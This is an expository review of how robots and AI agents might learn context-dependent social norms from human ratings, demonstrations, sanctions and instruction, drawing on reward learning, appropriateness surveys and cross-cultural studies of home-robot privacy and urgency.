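# Learning context-dependent social norms from human demonstrations and ratings

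## Norms, contexts and the kinds of human evidence

Social norms are the rules of conduct that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow, such as keeping quiet in a library or joining the back of a queue. Most of them hold only in some settings. Shouting is rude in a library but ordinary at a football match, and interrupting a meeting is rude except in an emergency such as a fire. People pick up these rules from each other, often without being taught. Researchers in norm learning study how an artificial agent, meaning a robot or a program that chooses its own actions, could learn them from people's ratings of actions, their own behavior, their reactions when someone breaks a norm, and what they tell newcomers. These researchers draw their account of norms mainly from psychology and philosophy, and their mathematics largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine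 learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high score.

### What counts as a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, within a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context. Two conditions apply: enough members of the community must actually follow the instruction, and enough of them must demand, to some degree, that the others follow it. They write this as an ordered list of five parts:

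N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the strength of demand, from −1 (strongest prohibition) through 0 (merely permitted) to +1 (strongest prescription). P is prevalence, the extent to which the community obeys the norm. Suppose a family strongly objects to anyone reading medical results aloud in front of guests, and almost nobody does it. Then S is the family, C is the presence of guests, A is reading the results aloud, and one might put D_f at −0.8 and P at 0.95. An agent that is unsure of either number can use a range instead, with a wide range indicating little evidence.

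Demand and prevalence usually rise and fall together, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give reasons to distinguish them. When a community's norms are changing, people sometimes keep demanding behavior that fewer and fewer of them practice. Almost everyone can also follow a weakly demanded norm if they benefit from doing so.

The demand condition separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, so this is a widespread preference, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do expect it of each other. Norms also differ from values. Honesty is an ideal that many different actions can serve, while a norm picks out a particular action in a particular context. The distinction between norms and preferences affects how AI systems should be designed. *Beyond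 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, rather than simply serve the preferences of a user or developer. For example, a robot's owner may like having every message shouted down the hall, but that alone doesn't make shouting acceptable to the rest of the household.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. The content can be arbitrary, such as a rule about headwear. Malle, Bello and Scheutz leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might maintain a norm without punishing anyone. I think their demand-based definition is safer for a learner, because an agent that equates norms with sanctions could conclude that everything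 is permitted in a household where nobody breaks the norms and so nobody is punished.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz's list of contextual elements includes the place, the time, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. Privacy and urgency are also part of context. Privacy here means whether an action exposes a person or information to people who should not see or hear it, and urgency means how much harm a delay would do.

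### Four kinds of evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* explains that once someone adopts a norm, it guides that person's own behaviour and serves as a standard for judging behaviour. Ratings, demonstrations, sanctions and instruction give an outsider different evidence about these two functions.

A rating is a person's judgement of how appropriate an action is in a described or shown context, given on a scale or as a yes or no. It directly shows the rater's standard for that action and context. Researchers can collect ratings of actions that nobody performs, which makes ratings a good way to find prohibitions. A rating does not show whether the rater follows the standard.

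A demonstration records what a person or other expert did, and in which context. It shows conduct directly, and demonstrations from many people give an estimate of how common that conduct is. But conduct has many causes. In an example from Malle, Bello and Scheutz, many people at the beach on a hot day eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Obedience to a prohibition is even harder to observe, since it usually consists of not doing something.

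A sanction is a visible reaction to an action, such as a frown, a reprimand or a fine. It shows directly that somebody treats the action as a violation, and its intensity is a clue to the strength of demand. A shouted rebuke, for example, suggests a stronger demand than a raised eyebrow. However, sanctions can be observed only after someone has broken the norm.

Instruction is a statement of the norm in speech, writing or signs. In principle it can convey every part of the tuple at once. "Everybody here makes a donation" is a claim about prevalence, while words like "suggested" and "required" show how strongly the norm is demanded. But people leave most of the context unstated. For example, a parent who tells a robot to be quiet at night probably hasn't thought about what it should do if a smoke alarm goes off.

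Malle, Bello and Scheutz classify the evidence a little differently. They leave out ratings and count the consequences of behaviour as a separate type. For example, waiting in line disadvantages the person who waits and benefits everyone else, and that pattern suggests a norm. Consequences can equally well be treated as part of a demonstration if the learner can see them.

### An invented robot with a message

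The following example is invented. A home robot has a message for its owner, who may not be alone. It can announce the message aloud, tell the owner quietly, or wait. The message may or may not be private, and it may or may not be urgent, which makes four contexts. The people of the household, acting as the community, rate each action from −3 (very inappropriate) to 3 (very appropriate):

| Context | Announce aloud | Tell the owner quietly | Wait |
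|---|---|---|---|
| Not private, not urgent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Not private, urgent | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Private, not urgent | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Private, urgent | −1 | 3 | −2 |

Waiting is best whenever the message is not urgent. If the message is urgent, the robot should announce it when anyone may hear it and deliver it quietly when it is private. The score for announcing an urgent message drops from 3 to −1 when the message is private, although the robot would make the same sounds in the same room.

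### Rewards and Markov decision processes

To act on such numbers, an agent needs a model of choice. The standard one is the Markov decision process, which has states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. The reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the agent. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

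Searching brings in cans now but may strand the robot later, so immediate reward is a poor guide to what it should do. The agent instead compares the *value* of each action, usually written Q, which is the reward it can expect at once plus the rewards it can expect afterwards if it goes on to choose well. Later rewards generally count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the best policy picks an action with the highest value. The calculation is simpler for the message robot if one choice ends the task and the robot takes the ratings as rewards, because the value of an action is then just its rating.

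The Markov condition requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. For norms, the state must also include whatever affects which conduct is appropriate. A state description that omits whether guests are in the room, for example, merges situations that call for different conduct, and planning cannot recover the distinction.

Norms are also hard to capture by rewarding only outcomes. Announcing a message and telling the owner quietly both end with an informed owner, so a reward for that outcome alone cannot favour one over the other. Malle, Rosen and colleagues make this point about polite and blunt ways of delivering information, and conclude that actions need a value of their own, apart from the states they lead to. They would also penalise the agent for violations without rewarding it for compliance. A robot standing still complies with countless prohibitions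 every second, so rewards for compliance would add up without limit. Li and colleagues similarly give the agent its ordinary task reward, minus a fixed penalty each time the community sanctions it.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways for a human expert to teach an agent. The expert can score the agent's behaviour, with positive numbers for good actions and negative numbers for bad ones, or perform the task and let the agent learn from the example. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the example to find the reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns good behaviour from it.

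Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which first formalised inverse reinforcement learning, treats this ambiguity as a central difficulty. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the learner observes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the usual assumptions about human choice, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent works in the environment where it learned. That guarantee does not hold in a new environment, which is a problem for learning norms because a robot will constantly have to apply them in new settings.

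Malle, Bello and Scheutz object that inverse reinforcement learning, without additions, does not distinguish what people do for their own benefit from what they do for the community's, or norms for everyone from norms for people in one role. An agent that saw thirty students behave one way and their teacher another would infer that the teacher was breaking the rules.

### The noisy-choice rule

Working backwards also requires an assumption about how people get from values to actions. Assuming that they always choose the best action is too strict, since a single slip would then rule out the true reward function. The common alternative allows for mistakes but makes bad ones rare:

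P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each action is its exp(β × value) divided by the total for all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe β as a measure of how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. For a message that is neither private nor urgent, the values of announcing it, passing it on quietly and waiting are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the rule predicts that a household member would announce it 9 per cent of the time, pass it on quietly 24 per cent of the time and wait 67 per cent of the time. At β = 3 the predicted probability of waiting rises to 95 per cent.

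A learner applies the rule in reverse to infer the reward function from observed actions. It starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function. After each action, it multiplies each belief by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses exactly this update for a robot that learns from demonstrations. Suppose the message robot starts with equal belief in the table above and in an alternative where privacy doesn't matter, so a private urgent message has the same ratings as any other urgent one (3, 1, −3). The robot then sees a family member deliver a private, urgent message quietly. At β = 1, that action has a probability of 0.98 under the table and 0.12 under the alternative, so belief in the table rises from 50 to 89 per cent.

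With β set to 3, the same act would bring belief to 99.8 per cent, and with β at 0.5, only to 76 per cent. So β also determines how much a learner infers from one observation, and a learner that sets it too high will treat someone's mistake as almost conclusive evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) identifies overestimating β as particularly harmful, partly for this reason.

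Jeon and colleagues extend the rule beyond demonstrations by treating each human signal as a choice from a set of options, some of them unstated, and working out what robot behaviour each option stands for. A scolding counts as a choice of what the person had expected over what the robot did. An instruction counts as a choice among the things the person could have said. For example, a robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have asked for it. If the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed, the learner multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of signal if needed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this approach to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

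Choices alone show which action people favour and by how much, but not which actions they find acceptable, because adding the same amount to every value in a context leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. People whose ratings are 0, 1 and 2 therefore behave just like people whose ratings are −2, −1 and 0, even though announcing the message is unobjectionable to the first group and a clear offence to the second. Ratings on a scale with a meaningful zero show where the line between acceptable and unacceptable lies.

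### What ignoring context costs

Now suppose the robot has all the ratings but doesn't know which context each one belongs to. It can only average the ratings for each action. If the four contexts are equally common, the averages are 0 for announcing, 1.25 for telling the owner quietly and −0.25 for waiting. The robot therefore always tells the owner quietly, which is the best action only in the private, urgent context. Its average rating is 1.25, while a robot that chose the best action in each context would average 2.5.

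Pooling demonstrations leads to a different mistake. If household members follow the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, across the four contexts they announce 25 per cent of the time, tell the owner quietly 36 per cent and wait 39 per cent. A robot that copies the most common action will always wait and receive an average rating of −0.25. The mix of contexts also matters. If nine messages in ten are not urgent, with private and non-private ones equally common, even the averaged ratings favour waiting, which is the worst available action for urgent messages.

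Detecting only part of the context still helps, but how much depends on which part. If the contexts are again equally common, a robot that can detect privacy but not urgency averages 1.5, and one that can detect urgency but not privacy averages 2. This is because privacy changes the best action only when the message is urgent. When it isn't, the household prefers the robot to wait regardless of privacy.

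## How judgements of one action change from setting to setting

Psychologists collect real judgements much as in the invented household, by having people rate every action in every context. Price and Bouffard introduced the method in 1974. They took 15 ordinary acts, such as talking, eating, running and shouting, from diaries that a group of students kept for a day. They paired each act with each of 15 situations, such as a class, a church and a job interview, which made 225 pairs. American college students then rated how appropriate each act would be in each situation. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) reports that these ratings differed mainly between behaviours and between situations, and much less between raters. If raters had disagreed about most pairs, an agent would have no shared standard to learn.

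### The grid in the United States

Eriksson and his co-authors kept the 15 situations and extended the list of behaviours to 37, adding acts such as whistling, bringing a dog and taking a selfie. This gave 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. Their participants, coincidentally also 555, were American adults they recruited online in January 2023. Each participant rated ten behaviours in five situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

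Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) reuse the data to test language models in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, and put the number of ratings at about 40 per cell. The typical standard error of a cell's average is 0.32, so the averages are fairly precise. But with 40 raters, an error of that size implies that single ratings typically lie about two points from the average.

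Judgements of reading vary widely by setting, with average ratings of 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. Reading is one of the quietest and least aggressive behaviours on the list, so noise can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that reading is part of what a class is for, while someone reading on a busy sidewalk is likely to walk into people.

Averaged over all 15 situations, shouting scores 2.83 and talking 7.06. The low average for shouting doesn't reflect the cases in which people would welcome it. Eriksson and colleagues mention shouting to warn others of a threat, but none of their 15 situations is an emergency. A robot that learned only from these ratings would have no evidence that an emergency changes how people judge an action.

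Some of the other cells are just as instructive when set beside the same behaviour's average:

| Behaviour | Average over 15 situations | Situation | Average there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 5.28 | In class | 7.89 |
| Read | 5.28 | In church | 6.43 |
| Read | 5.28 | On a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 |
| Run | 2.45 | In one's own room | 5.15 |
| Run | 2.45 | At a football game | 4.55 |
| Drink water | 7.70 | At a job interview | 5.39 |
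| Write | 4.91 | At a job interview | 4.94 |

The simplest way to predict a cell that nobody has rated is to add up two separate effects:

predicted rating = behaviour's average + situation's average − overall average

This formula assumes that a strict setting lowers every behaviour by the same amount. The job interview breaks that assumption. It lowers drinking water by 2.3 points and leaves writing where it was. Sampling error is far too small to account for the gap. The formula would fail on the message robot too, since urgency makes announcing a non-private message more acceptable and waiting much less so. (The cells in the table may be unusual. Strimling and colleagues published them because a language model misjudged them badly.)

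The formula still has some use. Eriksson and colleagues randomly split the situations into groups of seven and eight and computed each behaviour's average rating in both. Across four splits, the two sets of averages had correlations of 0.83 to 0.92. So a robot in an unfamiliar setting can start from how people usually judge an action and will often be roughly right, but it needs something more to detect when the usual judgement doesn't hold.

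### Three kinds of objection

A much larger survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, suggests what that might be. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports how 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in ten situations on a six-point scale. Each of the 150 scenarios received about 5,560 ratings worldwide. The samples were not representative, since more than half the participants were students and the average age was 27. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared students' averages with those of the full samples and found a correlation of 0.98. That is only mildly reassuring, because students make up most of the full samples.

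To find out why people object, the researchers also asked some participants to imagine someone who disapproved of the behaviour and to pick the main problem with it. Participants could say that it was vulgar (coarse, filthy or indecent), inconsiderate (bad for other people) or lacking in sense (it did the person no good). They could also answer "other" or say that no one would disapprove. Participants mostly picked vulgarity for kissing in a job interview, inconsiderateness for laughing out loud in a library, and lack of sense for reading a newspaper at the movies.

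Some of these objections depend on the setting much more than others. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the variation across the 150 scenarios the behaviour alone could explain, and attributed the rest to the situation. The situation's share was 9 per cent for vulgarity, 60 per cent for inconsiderateness and 79 per cent for lack of sense. Cursing is about as vulgar in one place as in another, but whether an action disturbs anyone or has a point depends on where it happens.

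This gives a learner a way to reason about a setting for which it has no ratings. It can carry its estimate of vulgarity over from other settings almost unchanged. It then has to work out whether the action would bother anyone in the new setting and whether it would serve a purpose there. A simple version of the calculation is:

predicted rating = usual rating − k × (share who would object here − usual share who object)

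Here "object" means calling the action inconsiderate or senseless, and k is the number of points the rating falls as the share of people who object goes from 0 to 100 per cent. Suppose the message robot has announced non-urgent messages in the kitchen, the garage and the garden. The household gave these announcements an average rating of 1 on its scale from −3 to 3, and 20 per cent of its members objected. The robot has estimated k at 5. It now has a message for someone in a room where a baby is asleep, and it expects 80 per cent to object. It therefore predicts a rating of 1 − 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −2, rather than the usual 1.

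Most of the difficulty is now in the estimate of 80 per cent, but that may be easier to learn than the rating itself, because one fact about a room bears on many actions. A sleeping baby makes announcing, singing and vacuuming inconsiderate because all three are loud, so a robot that knows the loudness of each action only has to learn that the room should be quiet. The US survey gives some support for describing behaviours by a few such properties. An index combining ratings of each behaviour's loudness, aggressiveness, use of space and pleasurableness explained 62 per cent of the differences between the behaviours' overall average ratings for appropriateness. Loudness alone correlated only weakly with appropriateness (−0.36). For example, people rated laughing nearly as loud as shouting, but laughing averaged 6.82 for appropriateness.

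In the Global Study, the researchers took each behaviour's deviations from its own average and found that ratings correlated at −0.95 with the combined share of people naming inconsiderateness or lack of sense. This correlation probably overstates how well the method works. One of the possible answers was that no one would disapprove, so the share naming some problem is partly another measure of disapproval. The researchers also calculated the correlation on the same 150 scenarios from which they took the objections. A proper test would leave out a whole situation, such as the library, estimate the objections there from facts about libraries, and compare the resulting predictions with people's ratings.

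The researchers divided the societies into two halves by how much weight people give to protecting individuals versus keeping groups together. The halves agreed closely about which scenarios raise which objection, with correlations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. They differed more in how much each objection counted. Societies that put individuals first were more permissive overall and more relaxed about vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. A robot that moved from one society to another could therefore keep most of what it had learned about which actions raise which objections, and relearn how much each objection counts.

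A system that learns these norms would also need updating as they change. In one comparison of 22 societies over about 20 years, the average rating of crying rose in every society, by a mean of 0.56 points, while ratings of flirting and arguing fell by about a third of a point.

Participants in the Global Study also rated how common each scenario is, and these ratings correlated with ratings of appropriateness at 0.84. So what people usually do, which is what demonstrations show, is a good clue to what they approve of. However, the ratings recorded impressions of frequency rather than counts, and people who disapprove of something may also assume that it is rare.

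Both surveys describe context almost entirely by place and occasion. Neither varies how urgent an action is, and both cover privacy only through places such as a restroom or one's own room. The published ratings also leave out who is acting and in what role. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give the example that a son or daughter may joke about their father, but a friend should not join in too eagerly. A grid could include roles, but every new feature multiplies the number of cells. Distinguishing four roles would increase the US grid from 555 cells to 2,220.

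### What people list and what they recognise

Rating grids are also limited because the researchers choose the behaviours. A grid can include playing cards in a church, for example, which people entering a church don't usually think about. To find out which norms a setting brings to mind, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of four everyday scenes each, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. People had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". They listed about 1.5 more prescriptions than prohibitions per scene.

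The researchers then took the ten most frequently named norms of each type for each scene, 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions, and checked how many appeared in more than one scene. Of the prescriptions, 70 (87.5 per cent) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions (46 per cent). The average number of other scenes in which a norm reappeared, out of a possible seven, was about 1 for prohibitions and about 0.125 for prescriptions.

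In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle give similar figures for a listing experiment with 100 people. Of the seven most common prescriptions for each scene, 95 per cent belonged to only one scene, as did 84 per cent of the permissions. The two reports share an author and a method, and may share data, so they support each other less than two independent experiments would.

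The percentages also depend on which scenes the researchers chose. A beach and a boardroom have little in common, but a café is similar to a restaurant, so if they had included one, some of the restaurant's prescriptions would presumably not have been unique.

A recognition experiment shows more of what the listing leaves out. Malle and colleagues showed 100 people a scene and then 14 actions one at a time, and asked whether each was prescribed there (or, for other participants, prohibited). Half of the actions came from the list for that scene, and half from the lists for other scenes. People almost unanimously accepted the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, but rejected those from other scenes only about half the time. Many prescriptions that people had listed for only one scene therefore also hold in others, where they don't come to mind. The figure of 87.5 per cent describes what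 a scene makes people think of, and overstates how much the norms differ between scenes.

For prohibitions, the difference between a scene's own norms and those from other scenes was much smaller. Reaction times followed the same pattern. People quickly recognised prescriptions that belonged to the scene and took substantially longer over those from other scenes. They were generally much slower with prohibitions, and were no faster when the prohibition belonged to the scene. If anything, they were slightly slower.

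Prohibitions apply across more settings than prescriptions do, so a robot learns more from each one. A robot that learns not to shout in the library can reasonably suspect that it shouldn't shout in the boardroom either, but it can't infer anything about boardrooms from knowing that people are supposed to borrow books in a library. However, prohibitions are hard to observe, and they come to mind less readily when people list norms, so Malle and colleagues expect human teachers to mention them less often as well. A robot that only watches and listens will probably end up with a good list of things to do but an incomplete list of things to avoid. It would do better to ask whether the specific action it is considering is prohibited.

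The prescriptions need a different approach. People think of them as soon as they enter a setting, and Malle and colleagues infer that people will expect a robot to know them immediately. Each scene has only a few, so a designer can collect most of the important ones in advance by asking people to list them.

### The same words in different rooms

So far the actions have been ones like "talk" or "read", but people also judge how someone carries them out. Tuttösí, Hughson and colleagues (2022), in *Read the Room*, tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot that played a waiter in front of 120 students. They used projected images, lighting and background sound to simulate six venues in a university theatre, from a fine-dining restaurant to a nightclub. In each venue, Pepper took an order from one student while the others watched. It did this three times, each in a different voice style. The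 styles differed in features such as pitch and speed, while the script and volume stayed the same.

The students rated how socially appropriate the voice was on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages for Pepper's neutral voice and for its joyful one, which is higher and faster:

| Venue | Neutral voice | Joyful voice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine dining | 5.30 | 4.30 |
| Lively restaurant | 4.48 | 5.68 |
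| Noisy bar | 4.41 | 5.29 |
| Nightclub | 3.88 | 5.46 |

The ranking of the voices reverses between fine dining and the three livelier venues. In the café and the quiet bar, no voice was rated clearly higher than the others. If a robot recorded its action only as "take the order", the same action would receive different ratings in the same room, and the robot's records would not show why. The message robot has the same problem, because its option of telling the owner quietly covers many ways of speaking.

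The third voice was based on how people speak in noisy places, where they raise their voices and change their pitch (the Lombard effect). Tuttösí and colleagues recorded eight people acting out restaurant scenes with background noise in their headphones, then built the robot voice to resemble the speakers' style in the loudest scenes. The students did not prefer it to the joyful voice, even in the loud venues. The imitation may have been poor, since the researchers could only adjust one of Pepper's existing voices. People may also want something different from a robot than from a human waiter, in which case copying human behaviour would not be enough. The results don't show which explanation is correct. The participants were also mostly computing students aged 18 to 24, so their preferences may not hold for other customers.

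### Stored rules or completed patterns

According to one account, people judge the same action differently in different settings because they store rules with conditions attached. Malle and colleagues picture a robot's version of these rules as a cube, with contexts along one side, actions along another and strength of demand along the third. Entering a context activates its slice of the cube, and an action with no entry in that slice counts as irrelevant there. Sarathy and colleagues write such rules in a logical form, with labels such as obligatory, forbidden or permissible. For example, yelling is forbidden in a library.

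The learner handles exceptions by dividing a context into narrower ones. In an example from Malle and colleagues, a nursing robot starts with the rule that it should be quiet in a patient's room. Later it learns that it should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself when it brings medication. The rules seem to contradict each other until the robot treats the three situations as variants of the same context.

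The other account explains most everyday behaviour without a list of rules. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a large language model continues a text. On this view, a person acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The answer comes from a network shaped by a lifetime of examples. Leibo and colleagues don't suppose that people literally ask themselves these questions.

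In one example of pattern completion, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She recalls relevant memories, such as that she is hungry and likes apples, and a trained network completes the pattern with "Alice eats the apple." If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, the network will probably have her eat the banana instead. If there were a plate in place of the banana, she wouldn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network's training already covers that.

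So this theory includes rules too. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words and recall when needed, from implicit norms, which people follow but could not state precisely. Their example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. The two accounts disagree about how much of ordinary conduct depends on stored rules, and the answer affects how a designer should have a robot learn norms. If people mostly use rules, the robot should collect the rules and their conditions. If people mostly complete patterns, the robot needs many examples, because the rules people report may leave out much of what they respond to.

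The existing evidence doesn't settle this. Leibo and colleagues point out that acting appropriately is usually fast and possible even when people are distracted, but following a well-practised rule could also be fast. They also argue mainly against theories in which people maximise a reward, rather than against stored rules.

The US grid is a slightly better test. Hardly anyone can have a stored rule about doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, yet participants rated scenarios like that along with the rest. This counts against the simplest version of the cube, in which an action without an entry has no normative status, but people could still work out an answer from a smaller set of general rules, such as "don't block other people's way".

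The reaction times are also hard to explain with the cube. If people filed all norms by context, a scene should speed up recognition of both its prescriptions and its prohibitions, but it did so only for prescriptions. Pattern completion is a plausible explanation, because a scene would call up what people do there, and the things they avoid are not part of that pattern. However, Leibo and colleagues didn't design their theory to explain this result, and stored rules could also explain it if people file prohibitions under broader headings than single scenes.

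Researchers could separate the accounts by changing a setting in small steps, such as raising the background noise in a café, and asking the same person at each step how appropriate it would be to speak loudly. A rule with a definite condition predicts that the rating will jump when the condition begins to hold, while pattern completion predicts a gradual change. The researchers would have to look at each person's ratings separately, because if people have different thresholds, their average will rise smoothly even when every individual's rating jumps. The test would not separate the accounts if the rules' conditions came in degrees.

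Teaching people a new and arbitrary norm might give a clearer answer. One group would hear the norm stated once, and the other would only watch many examples of people following it. After checking that both groups could apply the norm, the researchers would test them again while they kept a string of digits in mind. The theory of Leibo and colleagues implies that this distraction should impair the first group more, since its members must recall the statement, while the second group's practice has already changed the network. On the stored-rule account, both groups now have the same rule, so there is no obvious reason for distraction to affect them differently.

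## What people want when privacy and urgency conflict

The large rating surveys provide little evidence on how people weigh urgency against privacy. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) studied direct conflicts between the two in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*. They described 15 scenes with a home robot to 301 people in the United States and 435 in China. For each scene, participants separately rated two or three possible robot actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Everyone read all 15 scenes, but details such as the severity of a danger varied at random from person to person, so comparing people who read different versions of a scene shows the effect of those details.

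### The bathroom and the dinner table

In one scene, an emergency breaks out while the robot's owner is in the bathroom. The emergency is a fire in some versions and a burst pipe in others. The robot can barge in, which protects the owner's safety, or knock before entering, which protects their privacy.

In another scene, the owner is hosting a dinner, and the robot works out from the conversation that a guest may be allergic to an ingredient. It can interrupt and tell everyone, tell only the owner, or do nothing out of respect for table manners. In a third scene, which involves no danger, the robot is ordering groceries online and lacks some information, such as how the owner likes to pay. It can ask or look through the purchase history.

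| Scene | Option | US average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom emergency | Barge in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Bathroom emergency | Knock before entering | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Allergic guest | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| Allergic guest | Tell only the owner | highest of the three | highest of the three |
| Allergic guest | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Groceries | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
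| Groceries | Use the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 |

Americans preferred the robot to barge into the bathroom, while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock. Severity mattered too, since people favoured barging in more strongly for a fire than for a burst pipe. It explained 10.3 per cent of the variation in answers once other factors were set aside, compared with 3.9 per cent for the difference between countries in support for barging in. (These figures come from slightly different analyses, so the comparison is rough.)

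People still cared about privacy in an emergency, with average ratings for knocking above the scale's midpoint of 4 in both countries. However, these averages combine the fire with the burst pipe, so they don't show whether people still wanted a knock during the fire. Li and colleagues also set some versions in a bedroom, which could have shown how much the privacy of the room matters, but they don't report the comparison.

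The allergy was slight in some versions and severe in others, and Li and colleagues report no effect of severity in the text either. This doesn't establish that severity made no difference, because they describe their analysis as preliminary and cover only six of the 15 scenes.

### Why the discreet option wins

At the dinner table, both countries put telling only the owner first but disagreed about the other two options. Americans much preferred interrupting to silence, and Chinese participants preferred silence to interrupting. A simple calculation with the message robot shows how this pattern can arise. Let U be the harm that a delay would do and P the harm of letting everyone in the room hear the message. Then score each action as:

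score = U × share of the harm it prevents − P × share of the exposure it causes

Announcing the message prevents all the harm and causes all the exposure, so it scores U − P. Waiting does neither, so it scores 0. Suppose telling the owner quietly prevents only 80 per cent of the harm, because it takes longer, and still causes 10 per cent of the exposure, because someone might overhear. It then scores 0.8U − 0.1P.

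With these numbers, telling the owner quietly is the best action whenever P is between about 0.22 and 8 times U, so households that weigh privacy very differently can still agree on the best action. If U is 2 and P is 1, announcing scores 1, telling quietly 1.5 and waiting 0. If P is 3 instead, the scores are −1, 1.3 and 0. Telling quietly still ranks first, but announcing and waiting have swapped places, as they did between the two countries. In the bathroom, no option was as discreet, and the countries disagreed about which was best.

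The ranking depends only on the ratio of P to U, so it can't show which of the two differs between countries. Li and colleagues suggest that U differs, because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, a robot that concluded from the allergy answers that Chinese households care more about privacy or manners would be wrong, and might stay silent about dangers those households do take seriously. Asking participants how dangerous they thought the allergy was would help separate the explanations.

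The grocery answers also count against a general rule that Chinese users want more privacy. Participants in both countries preferred the robot to ask, but Chinese participants were more willing to let it search the purchase history. When the robot comments on someone's outfit, Chinese participants wanted more tact towards the owner (5.40) or the owner's friend (5.63) than towards a stranger (4.47), while the relationship made no significant difference to Americans. A robot that moved between the countries would therefore have to relearn which details matter as well as how much weight to give privacy.

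Besides nationality, the two groups differed in average age (40.6 for the Americans, 30.9 for the others) and in the online platform they came from. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Each group's ranking of the options is therefore better evidence than the gap between the groups' ratings of a single option.

Participants only imagined these scenes, and nobody was embarrassed at dinner or frightened by smoke, so their answers may not match how people would react to a real robot. The descriptions also told participants what was happening, whereas a real robot might mistake steam for smoke. Participants answered as the robot's owner, but the guest, who bears the risk, might rank the options differently. The guest might well prefer that the robot tell them quietly, an option the survey left out.

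### Privacy as appropriate flow

The calculation above assumes that the loss of privacy grows with the number of people who find something out. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, rejects that assumption. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the part of social life it belongs to. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) applies the theory to public surveillance. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that the theory may now be the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

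Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, calls these parts of social life contexts. They include healthcare, education and politics, and are much broader than the contexts in a rating survey. They are defined by their roles, activities and purposes, such as curing disease in healthcare, rather than by the places associated with them, such as hospitals.

A complete privacy norm specifies five things:

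- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement

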